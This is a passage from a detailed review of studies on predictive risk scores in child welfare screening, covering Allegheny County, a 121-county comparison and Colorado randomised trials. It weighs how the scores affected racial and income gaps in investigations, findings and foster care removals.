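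The estimated effect is a fall of 1.7 points, or 48 percent, in the removal gap, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a very small rise. Much of this uncertainty comes from the control group, which is much smaller than the group of discretionary referrals. The two methods give similar answers because the removal gap among abuse referrals fell by only 0.1 points.

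The size of the fall in the removal gap is harder to explain. The score can affect removals only by changing which families investigators visit. The gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points, and 9.2 percent of investigated referrals were followed by a removal within three months. If the referrals behind the narrower gap had an average chance of ending in removal, the removal gap would have shrunk by about 0.3 points. If they were three times as likely to end in removal, it would have shrunk by 0.9 points, about half the study's estimate.

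Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool changed the mix of investigated families as well as the number. Screeners may have investigated more white children at high risk of removal, fewer Black children at high risk, or both. The first possibility fits their unadjusted regression, in which the removal rate for white families rose by about half a percentage point after the launch. But most of the change in the gap between Black and white families came from a 1.4-point fall in the rate for Black families. Screeners investigated more of the highest-scoring Black families after the launch, which should have raised that rate.

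Something besides the score may have contributed to the fall in the removal gap. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that when the tool arrived, every office also adopted a "one caseworker" model, which changed who handled a family after screening. The control group would remove the effect of such a reform only if the reform affected abuse and neglect cases in the same way. The gap fell most among high-scoring families, as expected if the tool caused the fall. But most removals come from that group, so a change in investigators' habits would show up there too.

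A true effect of around 0.3 points would fall within the second method's margin of error. It would be a modest gain, closer to what Michigan's figures imply a hotline score can achieve.

### Missed cases and needless investigations

A smaller gap could come from worse decisions, for instance if screeners closed more referrals of Black children in danger, so the researchers also measured errors. They counted a false negative when screeners closed a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, as an investigation with no removal in the next six months and as an investigation with no substantiated allegation.

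| Share of discretionary referrals | White: before, after | Black: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal within six months | 1.5%, 1.2% | 3.0%, 2.7% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0%, 35.6% | 42.8%, 41.2% |
| Investigated, no substantiated allegation | 21.7%, 17.8% | 24.8%, 20.2% |

The false negative rate fell by 22 percent for white referrals and 11 percent for Black referrals. For both groups, the false positive rate fell by 4 percent under the first definition and 18 percent under the second.

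The average for false positives combines changes in opposite directions. Investigations without a removal became less common among families with low and medium scores but more common among those with high scores, for both Black and white families. The increase would be expected from the high-risk protocol, which sends more high-scoring families to investigation whether or not a removal follows. Under the second definition, false positives fell in every score band.

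The result on false negatives is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested only whether each rate had fallen. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for Black referrals, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The false negative analysis also has no control group, because the county investigates every abuse referral. If the county removed fewer children for any reason, fewer closed referrals would be followed by a removal, and screeners would appear to have missed fewer cases.

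There is some sign that this happened. The study's figures imply that the share of abuse referrals followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for white families and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black families. These declines, of about a quarter and a fifth, are at least as large as the declines in false negatives. But removals within three months of an abuse referral did not fall in the same way, and false negatives fell only among high scores, where the protocol applied. The evidence that the tool caught more children in serious danger is therefore suggestive but not firm.

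This analysis treats removal as a sign that a child was in serious danger. The researchers accept that some removals are mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a change over time is still informative. That is reasonable for comparing one group with itself over time, but the table does not show that screeners miss twice as many Black children in danger as white ones, because a gap in removals may reflect how investigators and judges treat the two groups.

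### The county's own evaluations

The county commissioned an evaluation of the tool before launching it. It awarded the contract to Stanford University in early 2016 after a competition, according to the Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince conducted the evaluation in two phases.

In the first phase, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the tool's launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They fitted a trend to the earlier months and tested whether it shifted at the launch. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose after the launch, but part of the gain later disappeared. The gains were larger or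 longer-lasting for white children and faded faster for Black children.

They also found that the share of children sent to investigation had been falling before the launch and then stopped falling, especially for Black children. Compared with the earlier trend, the first version of the tool kept more Black children in the system. If investigations of Black children were already falling faster than those of white children in 2015 and early 2016, some of the narrowing reported in the 2026 study may have begun before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend like this over their longer period, but they note that the gap was smaller than usual in the last quarter before the launch.

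The second phase compared the same earlier period with the year or so from late October 2019, when screeners were using a later version of the model. Before adjustment, the share of white children whom screeners sent to investigation rose slightly, from 42.2 to 43.2 percent, while the share of Black children rose from 49.0 to 56.6 percent. The gap doubled from 6.7 to 13.5 points. But after adjusting for the children's scores, ages, histories and other details, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reported that the gap had narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

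Both can be true because the adjusted figure compares children with similar scores. In the next table, the racial gap among high-scoring families disappears while the gap among all families grows.

| Invented example | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high score | 40% | 20% |
| High scores investigated: before, after | 60%, 80% | 50%, 80% |
| Other scores investigated, both periods | 40% | 40% |
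| All families investigated: before, after | 48%, 56% | 42%, 48% |

The default treats high-scoring families equally, but it applies to twice the share of Black families, so the overall gap grows from 6 points to 8. Something similar probably happened in Allegheny, where the ACLU found that the protocol would cover 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others. A policy change may also have widened the gap. Before September 2017, the county usually closed new referrals about families who already had an open case, but by 2019 it investigated most of them. The 2026 study excludes those families, which is one reason its raw gap could fall while this one rose.

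The second phase of the evaluation looked at removals among children whom screeners had sent to investigation. The adjusted share who entered foster care within 180 days fell from 8.7 to 5.0 percent for Black children and from 7.3 to 5.9 percent for white children. The county lists this as "100% of gap eliminated" in its summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

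The evaluators were more cautious, writing that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes around it, or know what would have happened without Covid-19. Removals after abuse referrals, which the tool could not affect, also fell by a third. The removal rate among investigated children can fall simply because screeners send investigators to more children who are in less danger.

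A simpler check uses the evaluators' counts and includes the children whose referrals screeners closed. Among all children in discretionary referrals, the share removed within 180 days fell from 5.9 to 4.5 percent for Black children and from 3.8 to 3.2 percent for white children, so the gap narrowed from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Among children in abuse referrals, the gap narrowed from 2.9 to 2.2 points. The gap therefore narrowed by about 0.3 points more in discretionary referrals than in abuse referrals, a difference that a general shift in removals does not explain. These figures are unadjusted and have a wide margin of error, so they do not contradict the larger estimate in the 2026 study, but they give it little support.

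In a research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported a much larger fall in the removal gap, from 4.3 to 1.2 points, or 73 percent. This figure comes from a 2023 draft of the Rittenhouse study, not from either Stanford evaluation, and covers only referrals that screeners had sent to investigation. In that draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues also reported a narrower gap in case openings, a result that does not appear in the published paper. The published estimate of 48 percent covers all discretionary referrals and should replace the earlier one.

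### Whether the gap closed because of white families

Some critics accept that the gap narrowed but object to how it happened. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, agreed on its blog that the tool had reduced disparities in investigations, but "in the worst possible" way. The argument is that if screeners closed the gap by investigating more white families, they left those families worse off without helping Black families. Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers who simulated decisions based on the score alone, made a similar point in a story published by the Pulitzer Center: "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

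Whether this is what happened depends on the period and on which families one counts.

| Change in the share investigated | White (points) | Black (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All referrals, to 2019, unadjusted | −0.7 | −4.0 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| All referrals, to 2019, adjusted for year and season | +2.5 | −0.8 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| All children, 2019–2020, unadjusted | +0.9 | +7.7 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
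| All children, 2019–2020, adjusted | +3.0 | +1.4 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
| High-risk protocol, 2019–2020, adjusted | +26.7 | +18.9 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

Contrary to the objection, screeners investigated a smaller share of Black families after the launch than before it, and about the same share of white families (first row). When the researchers adjust for year-to-year changes (second row), more of the narrowing in the racial gap comes from changes in the rate for white families, but the rate for Black families still does not rise.

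The last row, which covers the group where the gap closed most, supports the objection. Before the tool, screeners investigated 51.6 percent of white children and 58.7 percent of Black children who would have fallen under the protocol. With the tool, they investigated 78.3 percent of white children and 77.6 percent of Black children in that group. The gap closed because the rate rose more for white children, but it also rose steeply for Black children. Since a larger share of Black households have high scores, the protocol may have added slightly more investigations per 100 Black households than per 100 white ones. Combining the ACLU's shares with these increases gives roughly six per 100 Black households and five per 100 white ones.

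After the score was introduced, screeners investigated a smaller share of both Black and white children with lower scores. In the group with the lowest scores and no young children, the adjusted investigation rate fell from 35.3 to 25.7 percent for Black children and from 30.9 to 24.8 percent for white children. So the tool spared some Black families an investigation, mainly those with low scores.

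These figures don't show whether families are better off, because that depends on what an investigation does to them. If investigations protect children, the figures suggest that screeners had been overlooking white children in danger, as Baron and colleagues suspect Michigan's investigators do, and that the protocol corrected this. False negatives also changed more for white families, which fits that reading. If investigations mostly frighten parents and lead to little help, the protocol exposed more high-scoring families of both races to harm, even though it narrowed the racial gap.

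Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the harms and benefits of an investigation, but they argue that the tool probably helped both groups. It would have done harm overall only if the extra needless investigations at high scores outweighed the benefits of fewer needless investigations at lower scores and fewer missed cases at high scores. They think this is unlikely because high-scoring families may receive useful services even when no child is removed, and because there is no obvious reason an investigation would hurt these families more than others.

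This argument is fair if one trusts removals as a sign of danger, but someone who thinks the county removes many children needlessly would count some of the "missed cases" as families who had avoided a mistake. The argument also adds together gains and losses for different people, since a family with a score of 19 gets no benefit when screeners leave a family with a score of 6 alone. Rittenhouse is now studying the effects of investigation directly, using children at the protocol's cut-off.

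### No estimates by class

None of these studies estimates whether the tool changed the gap between poor and better-off families. The 2026 study adjusts for the type of allegation, including inadequate housing, but does not report results by income or a proxy for it. The two Stanford evaluations break their results down by race, age and risk score.

The class gap may not have moved in the same direction as the racial gap. The protocol sharply increased investigations of high-scoring families, and the ACLU found that a record of public behavioural health care could raise a score. If poorer families of every race have more such records, the protocol could have widened the gap between families who rely on public services and those who do not, even as it narrowed the gap between Black and white families with equal scores.

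## What a comparison across 121 counties found about race and poverty

The Allegheny studies don't settle whether a score can narrow the racial gap while widening the gap between poor and better-off families. The main evidence that it might comes from Eiermann's study of 121 counties that adopted scores for use during investigations. After adoption, investigators substantiated maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children and more often for high-risk children, who tended to come from poorer families. The evidence on high-risk children is stronger than the evidence on race, and neither result covers removal from home.

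### Investigations before and after adoption

The study covers 1,028,074 investigations in Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, New Hampshire, New York and Oklahoma, where agencies adopted scores between 2016 and 2019. In 116 of the counties the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags children at high risk of another maltreatment finding. The other five, all large New York counties, used different tools. None of the counties used a score at the hotline, so any effect should come from decisions by investigators and their supervisors. In Michigan, that stage accounted for most of the unwarranted disparity.

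Eiermann compared the 12 months after a county adopted a risk model with the 12 months before. Each later investigation was matched to earlier ones in the same county that involved a child of the same race and sex, the same type of allegation and the same history of maltreatment findings. The matched children were also close in age and were referred at a similar time of year. Eiermann then used a regression to adjust for any steady trend, local poverty, agency funding and the share of the county's children under investigation.

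The comparison excludes counties that never adopted a tool, because they might differ from the others in unknown ways. But most agencies adopted their tool across a whole state on one date. Without the excluded counties, if a state changed its training or its definition of neglect in the same year, the comparison would attribute the result to the tool. A second analysis, using between 8 and 27 weeks of data, found a sudden drop in substantiation at the adoption date. This partly addresses the problem, because a reform that took hold gradually would not produce a sudden drop, though one launched together with the tool could.

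The results may not apply to small or rural counties. The federal data do not identify counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year, so the comparison covers only 121 of the 335 counties where investigators had scores.

Overall, substantiation fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4 percent relative to the 2019 national rate of 19.5 percent of investigations. The decline was 0.5 points in the Eckerd counties alone and 1.6 points in the five New York counties, so a few places with different tools made the average decline larger. The study can't show whether investigators made fewer mistaken findings or missed more maltreatment.

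### Differences by race

The last column of the table gives results for a made-up adoption date one year before the real one, when the score could not have had any effect.

| Change in substantiation (points) | Main estimate | Standard error | Months 3 to 10 only | Made-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | 0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
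| Hispanic | −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

In the main results, the falls for Black and Hispanic children were statistically significant and the fall for white children was not. Eiermann suggests that scores may partly offset bias in workers' decisions. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the groups differ. The Black and white estimates are only 0.3 points apart. If they are independent, the standard error of that difference is

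√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 points

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 1.1-point narrowing of the gap to a 0.5-point widening. The main result therefore can't show that the score affected Black and white children differently. The difference between Hispanic and white children is larger, at 0.7 points, but its standard error is 0.5, so it could also be due to chance.

Other versions of the analysis do not settle the question. When Eiermann dropped children whose demographic details were missing, the difference between Black and white children shrank to 0.1 points. To allow for agencies that were slow to start using the tool, another version compared only months 3 to 10 after adoption with the same months a year earlier. In that version, substantiation rose for white children, stayed level for Black children and fell for Hispanic children. The difference between Hispanic and white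 children is probably too large to be due to chance. The difference between Black and white children is 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 0.8, and comes entirely from the rise for white children.

The figures for months 3 to 10 are also hard to reconcile with each other. Changes of +1.0, 0.0 and −1.2 could produce an overall change of −0.8 only if at least two thirds of the children were Hispanic, which is far above their share in any of the eight states, or if the rate fell enormously for children of other races. The separate models for each group may explain some of the mismatch. A missing minus sign on the white estimate would also explain some of it, and would mean that substantiation fell for white children but not for Black children, widening the gap. However, Eiermann describes the result as a significant difference between white and non-white children, which fits the printed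 sign better.

The test with a made-up adoption date gives a separate reason to doubt the result for Hispanic children. Their substantiation rate rose by 1.3 points after that date, as much as it fell after the real one. Either the method can produce a change this large when no risk score is in use, or the rate was unusually high in the year before adoption and then returned to normal.

Errors in the records may also hide real differences. Race was missing for 12.6 percent of children in 2019. Eiermann recovered about a quarter of the missing values from other years and filled in the rest to match each county's racial mix. Filling in values this way would tend to make the racial groups look more alike.

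The study contradicts the prediction that scores would sharply increase findings against Black and Hispanic families. It is much weaker evidence that scores narrowed the gap between these families and white families.

### Children at the highest risk

Eckerd's scores are proprietary, so Eiermann built a substitute, a LASSO model trained on data from similar counties that had not adopted a score. The model used a child's age, sex and maltreatment history to predict whether the child would be the subject of another maltreatment finding within 12 months. The next table divides children into tenths by this predicted risk.

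| Risk tenth | Change in substantiation (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | +0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 (highest) | +2.1 | 0.7 |

Only the results in the second and tenth rows are statistically significant. One would expect a rise at the top if a flag leads a caseworker and a supervisor to review the file again and find more evidence. Workers may also pay little attention to ordinary scores. Eiermann and colleagues later analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

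Each tenth contains about the same number of children, so the average of the ten estimated changes should be close to the overall estimate. But the average is about +0.3 points, while the overall estimate is −0.8. Eiermann does not explain the discrepancy.

One possible cause is that the analysis matched children and estimated the effect separately within each tenth, so each tenth probably had its own adjustment for trends over time. Another is the risk model's inputs. One of the strongest predictors was a confirmed finding of neglect, which the paper lists separately from a prior maltreatment finding. If the neglect finding came from the same investigation, the model sorted children partly by the outcome the study then measured, and the estimates for the tenths would be unreliable. The paper describes the inputs generally as "prior maltreatment history", which suggests that the finding came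 from an earlier investigation, but the wording is ambiguous.

If the overall estimate is right and the estimates for every tenth are too high by the same amount, about 1.1 points, the true rise in the highest tenth is about 1.0 point, which would no longer be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.7. The difference between the highest and lowest tenths would still be 2.8 points, more than three times its standard error. The study is therefore better evidence that investigators' findings shifted towards high-risk children than that high-risk children faced more findings in absolute terms.

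In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a hotline risk score using about 130,000 observations from a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals but had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded over time. If poorer families tend to have higher scores, a tool like this could widen the class gap even without more investigations of poor families, because better-off families would get most of the reduction in investigations.

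### From risk to poverty

Eiermann inferred the effect on poor families from their place on the risk scale. Families in the highest tenth of predicted risk were 2.2 times as likely as those in the lowest to receive public assistance, such as food stamps or Medicaid, and 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated family. Predicted risk was associated with public assistance even after controlling for race and ethnicity. Eiermann therefore interprets the rise in the highest tenth as an increase in state intervention among poor children in general.

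The figures don't support a claim that strong. If families in the highest tenth are 1.4 times as likely as average to receive assistance, that tenth contains only about 14 percent of all families who receive it. The other 86 percent are in tenths where substantiation changed much less or fell.

The size of the effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that 40 percent of investigated families receive assistance. About 14 percent of those families and 7 percent of the others would then be in the highest tenth. A 2.1-point rise for everyone in that tenth would add about 0.3 points to the substantiation rate for families on assistance and 0.15 points for the rest. The class gap would widen by about 0.15 points, and the falls in the lowest two tenths would add a little more. The effect could be larger if investigators responded more strongly to flags for poor families, or could disappear if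 they responded more strongly to flags for other families.

Eiermann used the federal file's public assistance field to describe the risk groups but not to estimate effects. Comparing families with and without assistance would be a more direct test, but it would raise the same doubts about the field's quality as the 2.2 figure does.

The study tested whether the effect of scores varied with a county's poverty rate, average income, share of children from minority groups, or agency workload, and found no significant relationship with any of them. This is limited evidence about families, because scores could affect poor and better-off families differently in every county and still have the same average effect in rich and poor counties.

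The results by race and by risk can both be true, even though Black families are more likely to be poor. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 Black children, 150 of whom are at high risk. If substantiation rises by 2.1 points among those 150 and falls by 1.3 points among the other 850, the first group has about three more findings and the second has 11 fewer. The rate for all Black children then falls by 0.8 points, as in the study, even though it rises for those at high risk. These numbers are invented because Eiermann did not report results by race and risk together, so it is unknown whether poor Black families had more findings against them or fewer.

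### Later findings of maltreatment

Eiermann found no sign that the extra findings led agencies to prevent further maltreatment, which the Eckerd tool is meant to help them do. Such a benefit might have justified the burden on families. The share of children with another substantiated finding within 12 months rose by 1.3 percentage points after counties adopted the tool (1.6 for Black children and 0.3 for white children). But it also rose by 1.3 points after the made-up date, so the score probably did not cause the increase. Whatever did cause it could also have hidden a small benefit.

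Another study of the same tool had a similar result. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (Parker, Williams and colleagues, 2022) followed children whom the model rated as high-risk in a state that used the tool throughout its child welfare agency. Reviewers coached the investigators on these cases. The odds of severe repeat maltreatment within 12 months were 1.05 times those under usual practice. Parker and colleagues suggest that this outcome may be too distant for a tool meant to improve the quality of one investigation. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the case for accepting more findings against high-risk families in order to protect their children.

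### Removals and family income

Eiermann did not measure removals because the federal maltreatment file records placements inconsistently. Researchers can link it to the federal foster care file, but when a child had more than one investigation, as around 13 percent did in 2019, they cannot reliably tell which one led to a placement.

A change in substantiation could have little effect on removals. Investigators would probably have substantiated the clearest cases without a score, so the additional findings may come from borderline cases, which are less likely to reach court. If one in ten of the additional findings in the highest tenth ended in removal, the 2.1-point rise in substantiation would add only 0.2 points to that group's removal rate. But a flag could affect removals without changing findings, because an agency can go to court before the investigation ends.

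*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. It tested how giving supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records affected removals. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The pattern across the 121 counties was similar, but the trial provides better evidence that the score caused it.

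The score also reduced later referrals. Some of that reduction may reflect the additional placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents someone might report. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron said that a high score is a prediction that a child will be removed, not an instruction to remove the child. Supervisors may still have treated a high score as a reason for removal, or they may have looked more closely at families with high scores and found real danger.

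The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. But if half the referrals came with a score and "highest risk" means the top tenth, only about 240 referrals in each half were at highest risk, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in the racial gap among them.

No published study appears to have measured how a risk score changes removals by family income. The Northampton trial's abstract gives results by race but not by income, and the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills addresses income mainly through gaps in harm to children. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Parker and colleagues found that scores increased investigations of poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others, but that result concerns investigations, not removals. A United Nations report mentioned by StateScoop argues that data tools used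 to identify and investigate families can burden low-income and minority families most, but the StateScoop article gives no estimate of the effect on removals. If investigators in Northampton removed more high-scoring children, and high-scoring families there were poorer than average, the class gap in removals probably widened.

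## What randomised trials in Colorado found

Two Colorado counties have tested hotline risk scores in randomised trials, in which workers can see the scores for only a randomly chosen group of families. This avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after studies, because a change in policy or training should affect both groups alike. In one trial, when workers could see the score, children had fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, although workers opened no more investigations. Workers also appeared to investigate low-scoring Black children less often. But few of the children were Black, and the trial was much too small to show whether the score affected foster care placement.

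### How the trial worked

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where 92 percent of residents are white and the median household income is about 15 percent above the national median. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss the latest referrals. They hear the caller's account, look up the family's history and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30 percent of referrals.

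Like Allegheny's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal within two years. The team sees a score for every child, with the highest shown most prominently, and a chart of the chance of removal at each score. That chance is below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. There is no default decision for any score. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the tool but did not require them to, and investigators did not receive the score.

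Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it came up for review. Teams used the same screen for both groups but could see scores only for the first. Families stayed in their group if someone reported them again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73 percent of the children in the first group. Grimon and Mills compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not the team had looked at the score, so their results measure the effect of making a score available.

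A software error overwrote the original group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers dropped these children. A later correction moved another 80 children into the group with scores. It also made larger sets of siblings with no mother on file more likely to end up in that group, so the researchers adjusted for the number of siblings. After this adjustment, the two groups were similar in age, race, score and past hospital visits.

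### Fewer hospital visits without more investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend directly on the agency's decisions. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, to exclude those that an investigation might prompt.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Score hidden | Change when shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
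| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard, but all six differences are in the same direction. The trial's researchers averaged them into a harm index, which gives each type of visit equal weight. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

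The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them, and other ways of combining them gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent (p = 0.004), but this test was not in the original plan either. The estimated effect has also changed between drafts. An early abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) reported a 32 percent fall in injury hospitalisations. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score made children safer, but the benefit could be much smaller than 21 percent.

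The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing different families to investigate. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, which suggests that the teams left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6 percent when it was hidden.

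Grimon and Mills think the score helped the teams focus on information it did not contain. The score summarised the family's history but did not take the new allegation into account. When a score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty.

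This explanation requires investigations to be very effective. Teams closed about 70 percent of cases, so a fall of 0.06 in that group accounts for about 0.04 of the overall fall of 0.05. Better selection by itself only moves endangered children from the closed cases into the investigated ones, so harm among investigated children should have risen unless the visits prevented it. The estimates imply that it fell slightly, so investigations would have had to prevent all of the additional harm. That is possible, but the true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

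### Gaps in harm by race and income

When the score was hidden, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food stamps all had a higher average harm index than other children. All four gaps were smaller when the score was available.

| Group compared with all other children | Gap, score hidden | Change when shown | Standard error of change | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
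| Black | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Hispanic | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Girls | 0.092 | −0.074 | 0.045 | 80% |
| Receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −0.061 | 0.045 | 55% |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. For families on food stamps, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from closing the gap completely to widening it by about a quarter. For Black children, the score could have eliminated the gap or more than doubled it.

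Earlier drafts reported much stronger evidence, including a joint test of the four changes with a p-value below 0.01. Grimon and Mills later found that the statistical software had handled the four comparisons incorrectly, and they withdrew the result. The old claim still appears in a September 2023 summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which cites the Colorado trial in support of the department's own findings and marks a 56 percent fall in hospitalisation disparities as statistically significant.

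The researchers now also present a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior belief about the effect. For someone who initially considers every effect from a 200 percent reduction in the gap to a 200 percent increase equally likely, the results imply a roughly nine in ten chance that the score narrowed the gap for families on food stamps, and about a seven in ten chance that it did so for Black children. Someone who began with good reason to expect a harmful effect would be less persuaded.

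These gaps measure what happened to children, not how the agency treated them. A score could reduce injuries among poor children by leading the agency to investigate more of their families, or to choose better which of them to investigate. But the results on class are more informative than those on race, because 2,977 of the children came from families on food stamps and only 170 were recorded as Black.

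### Investigations of low-scoring Black children

When the score was hidden, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills found no clear gap for Hispanic children, girls or children on food stamps. Giving teams access to the score reduced the gap for Black children by an estimated 13 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 34 points to an increase of 8, so the overall change could be due to chance.

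The reduction came almost entirely from children with scores below the median. The next table gives the investigation rates calculated from the main regression.

| Share of children investigated | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black, lower half of scores | 69.3% | 32.4% |
| Other, lower half of scores | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Black, upper half of scores | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| Other, upper half of scores | 31.5% | 30.5% |

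The gap fell from 43 points to 2 among low-scoring children, a statistically significant change, but stayed at 11 points among high-scoring children. Teams may have been treating Black families as risky in general, and a low score may have given them a reason to reconsider. The researchers detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, though they had too few cases to rule one out.

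The size of the change is hard to trust. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than high-scoring ones, which is odd even for a biased team. Chance may partly explain this, because the comparison splits only 170 Black children into four groups, by score and by whether the team could see it, and the smallest group has 23. Teams decide for a whole household at once, and the average referral lists more than two children, so that group may represent little more than a dozen decisions. A few families with unusually serious allegations could account for much of the 69 percent.

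The result also depends on how the researchers defined race and risk. The agency had no record of race for 29 percent of the children, and the main analysis counts them as not Black. When the researchers added race from hospital records, the estimated reduction among low-scoring children fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction was also not significant when they used the full scale from 1 to 20, as they had planned before the trial, instead of dividing the scores into halves. Every version of the analysis estimated a narrower gap, so the trial gives some support to the claim that a score can reduce unequal treatment at the hotline, but it does not reliably show by how much.

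### Why the trial could not settle the effect on removals

Grimon and Mills included removals from home in the plan they filed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials in advance. In the group without scores, 3.5 percent of children were removed at least once. The rate was 0.27 percentage points higher in the group with scores, but the standard error was 0.73 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half.

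Grimon and Mills estimate that their trial had about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals if the score had caused one. Their estimate of this chance, known as statistical power, appears to assume a lenient significance threshold, a p-value of 0.10. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the standard error implies a power of about 11 percent.

The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold only if the score changed the removal rate by about 2 percentage points, more than half of the rate itself. A hotline score is unlikely to change the rate that much. Teams in this county investigate only 30 percent of referrals, and about 3 percent of investigated children enter foster care within 90 days, so fewer than one referred child in 100 is removed this way. Detecting a 15 percent change with the same design would take about 70,000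 children.

The lack of a detectable effect is therefore not evidence that the score left removals unchanged. An effect could go in either direction, because better-chosen investigations could uncover more children who need to leave home or bring help early enough to keep some families together.

The trial provides even less evidence about the racial gap in removals. If Black children had the average removal rate, about three of the roughly 85 in each group would have entered foster care. Even if the score had prevented all three removals in its group, the trial could have missed the effect, because chance alone would put three removals in the same group a quarter of the time. The larger number of children on food stamps would allow a better comparison by class, but Grimon and Mills do not report how the score affected removals by income.

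The Northampton County trial was about the same size, but Baron and colleagues did detect an effect on placements. This may be because supervisors there used the score during investigations, much closer to the decision to remove a child.

### If the Colorado score had decided alone

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score had replaced the teams. They could not test this directly because state law requires the agency to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse within a family, and bars it from investigating others, regardless of the score. Instead, they took the children whose teams had not seen their scores and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30 percent with the highest scores.

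Under this rule, the agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. For each of the four groups in the study, the gap in investigation rates was also larger under the rule than when teams could see the score and decided for themselves, although some of these differences were imprecise. The estimate needs few assumptions because the researchers knew every child's score and only had to hold the number of investigations constant. The result resembles the simulation of Allegheny's first model, but also gives direct evidence on class.
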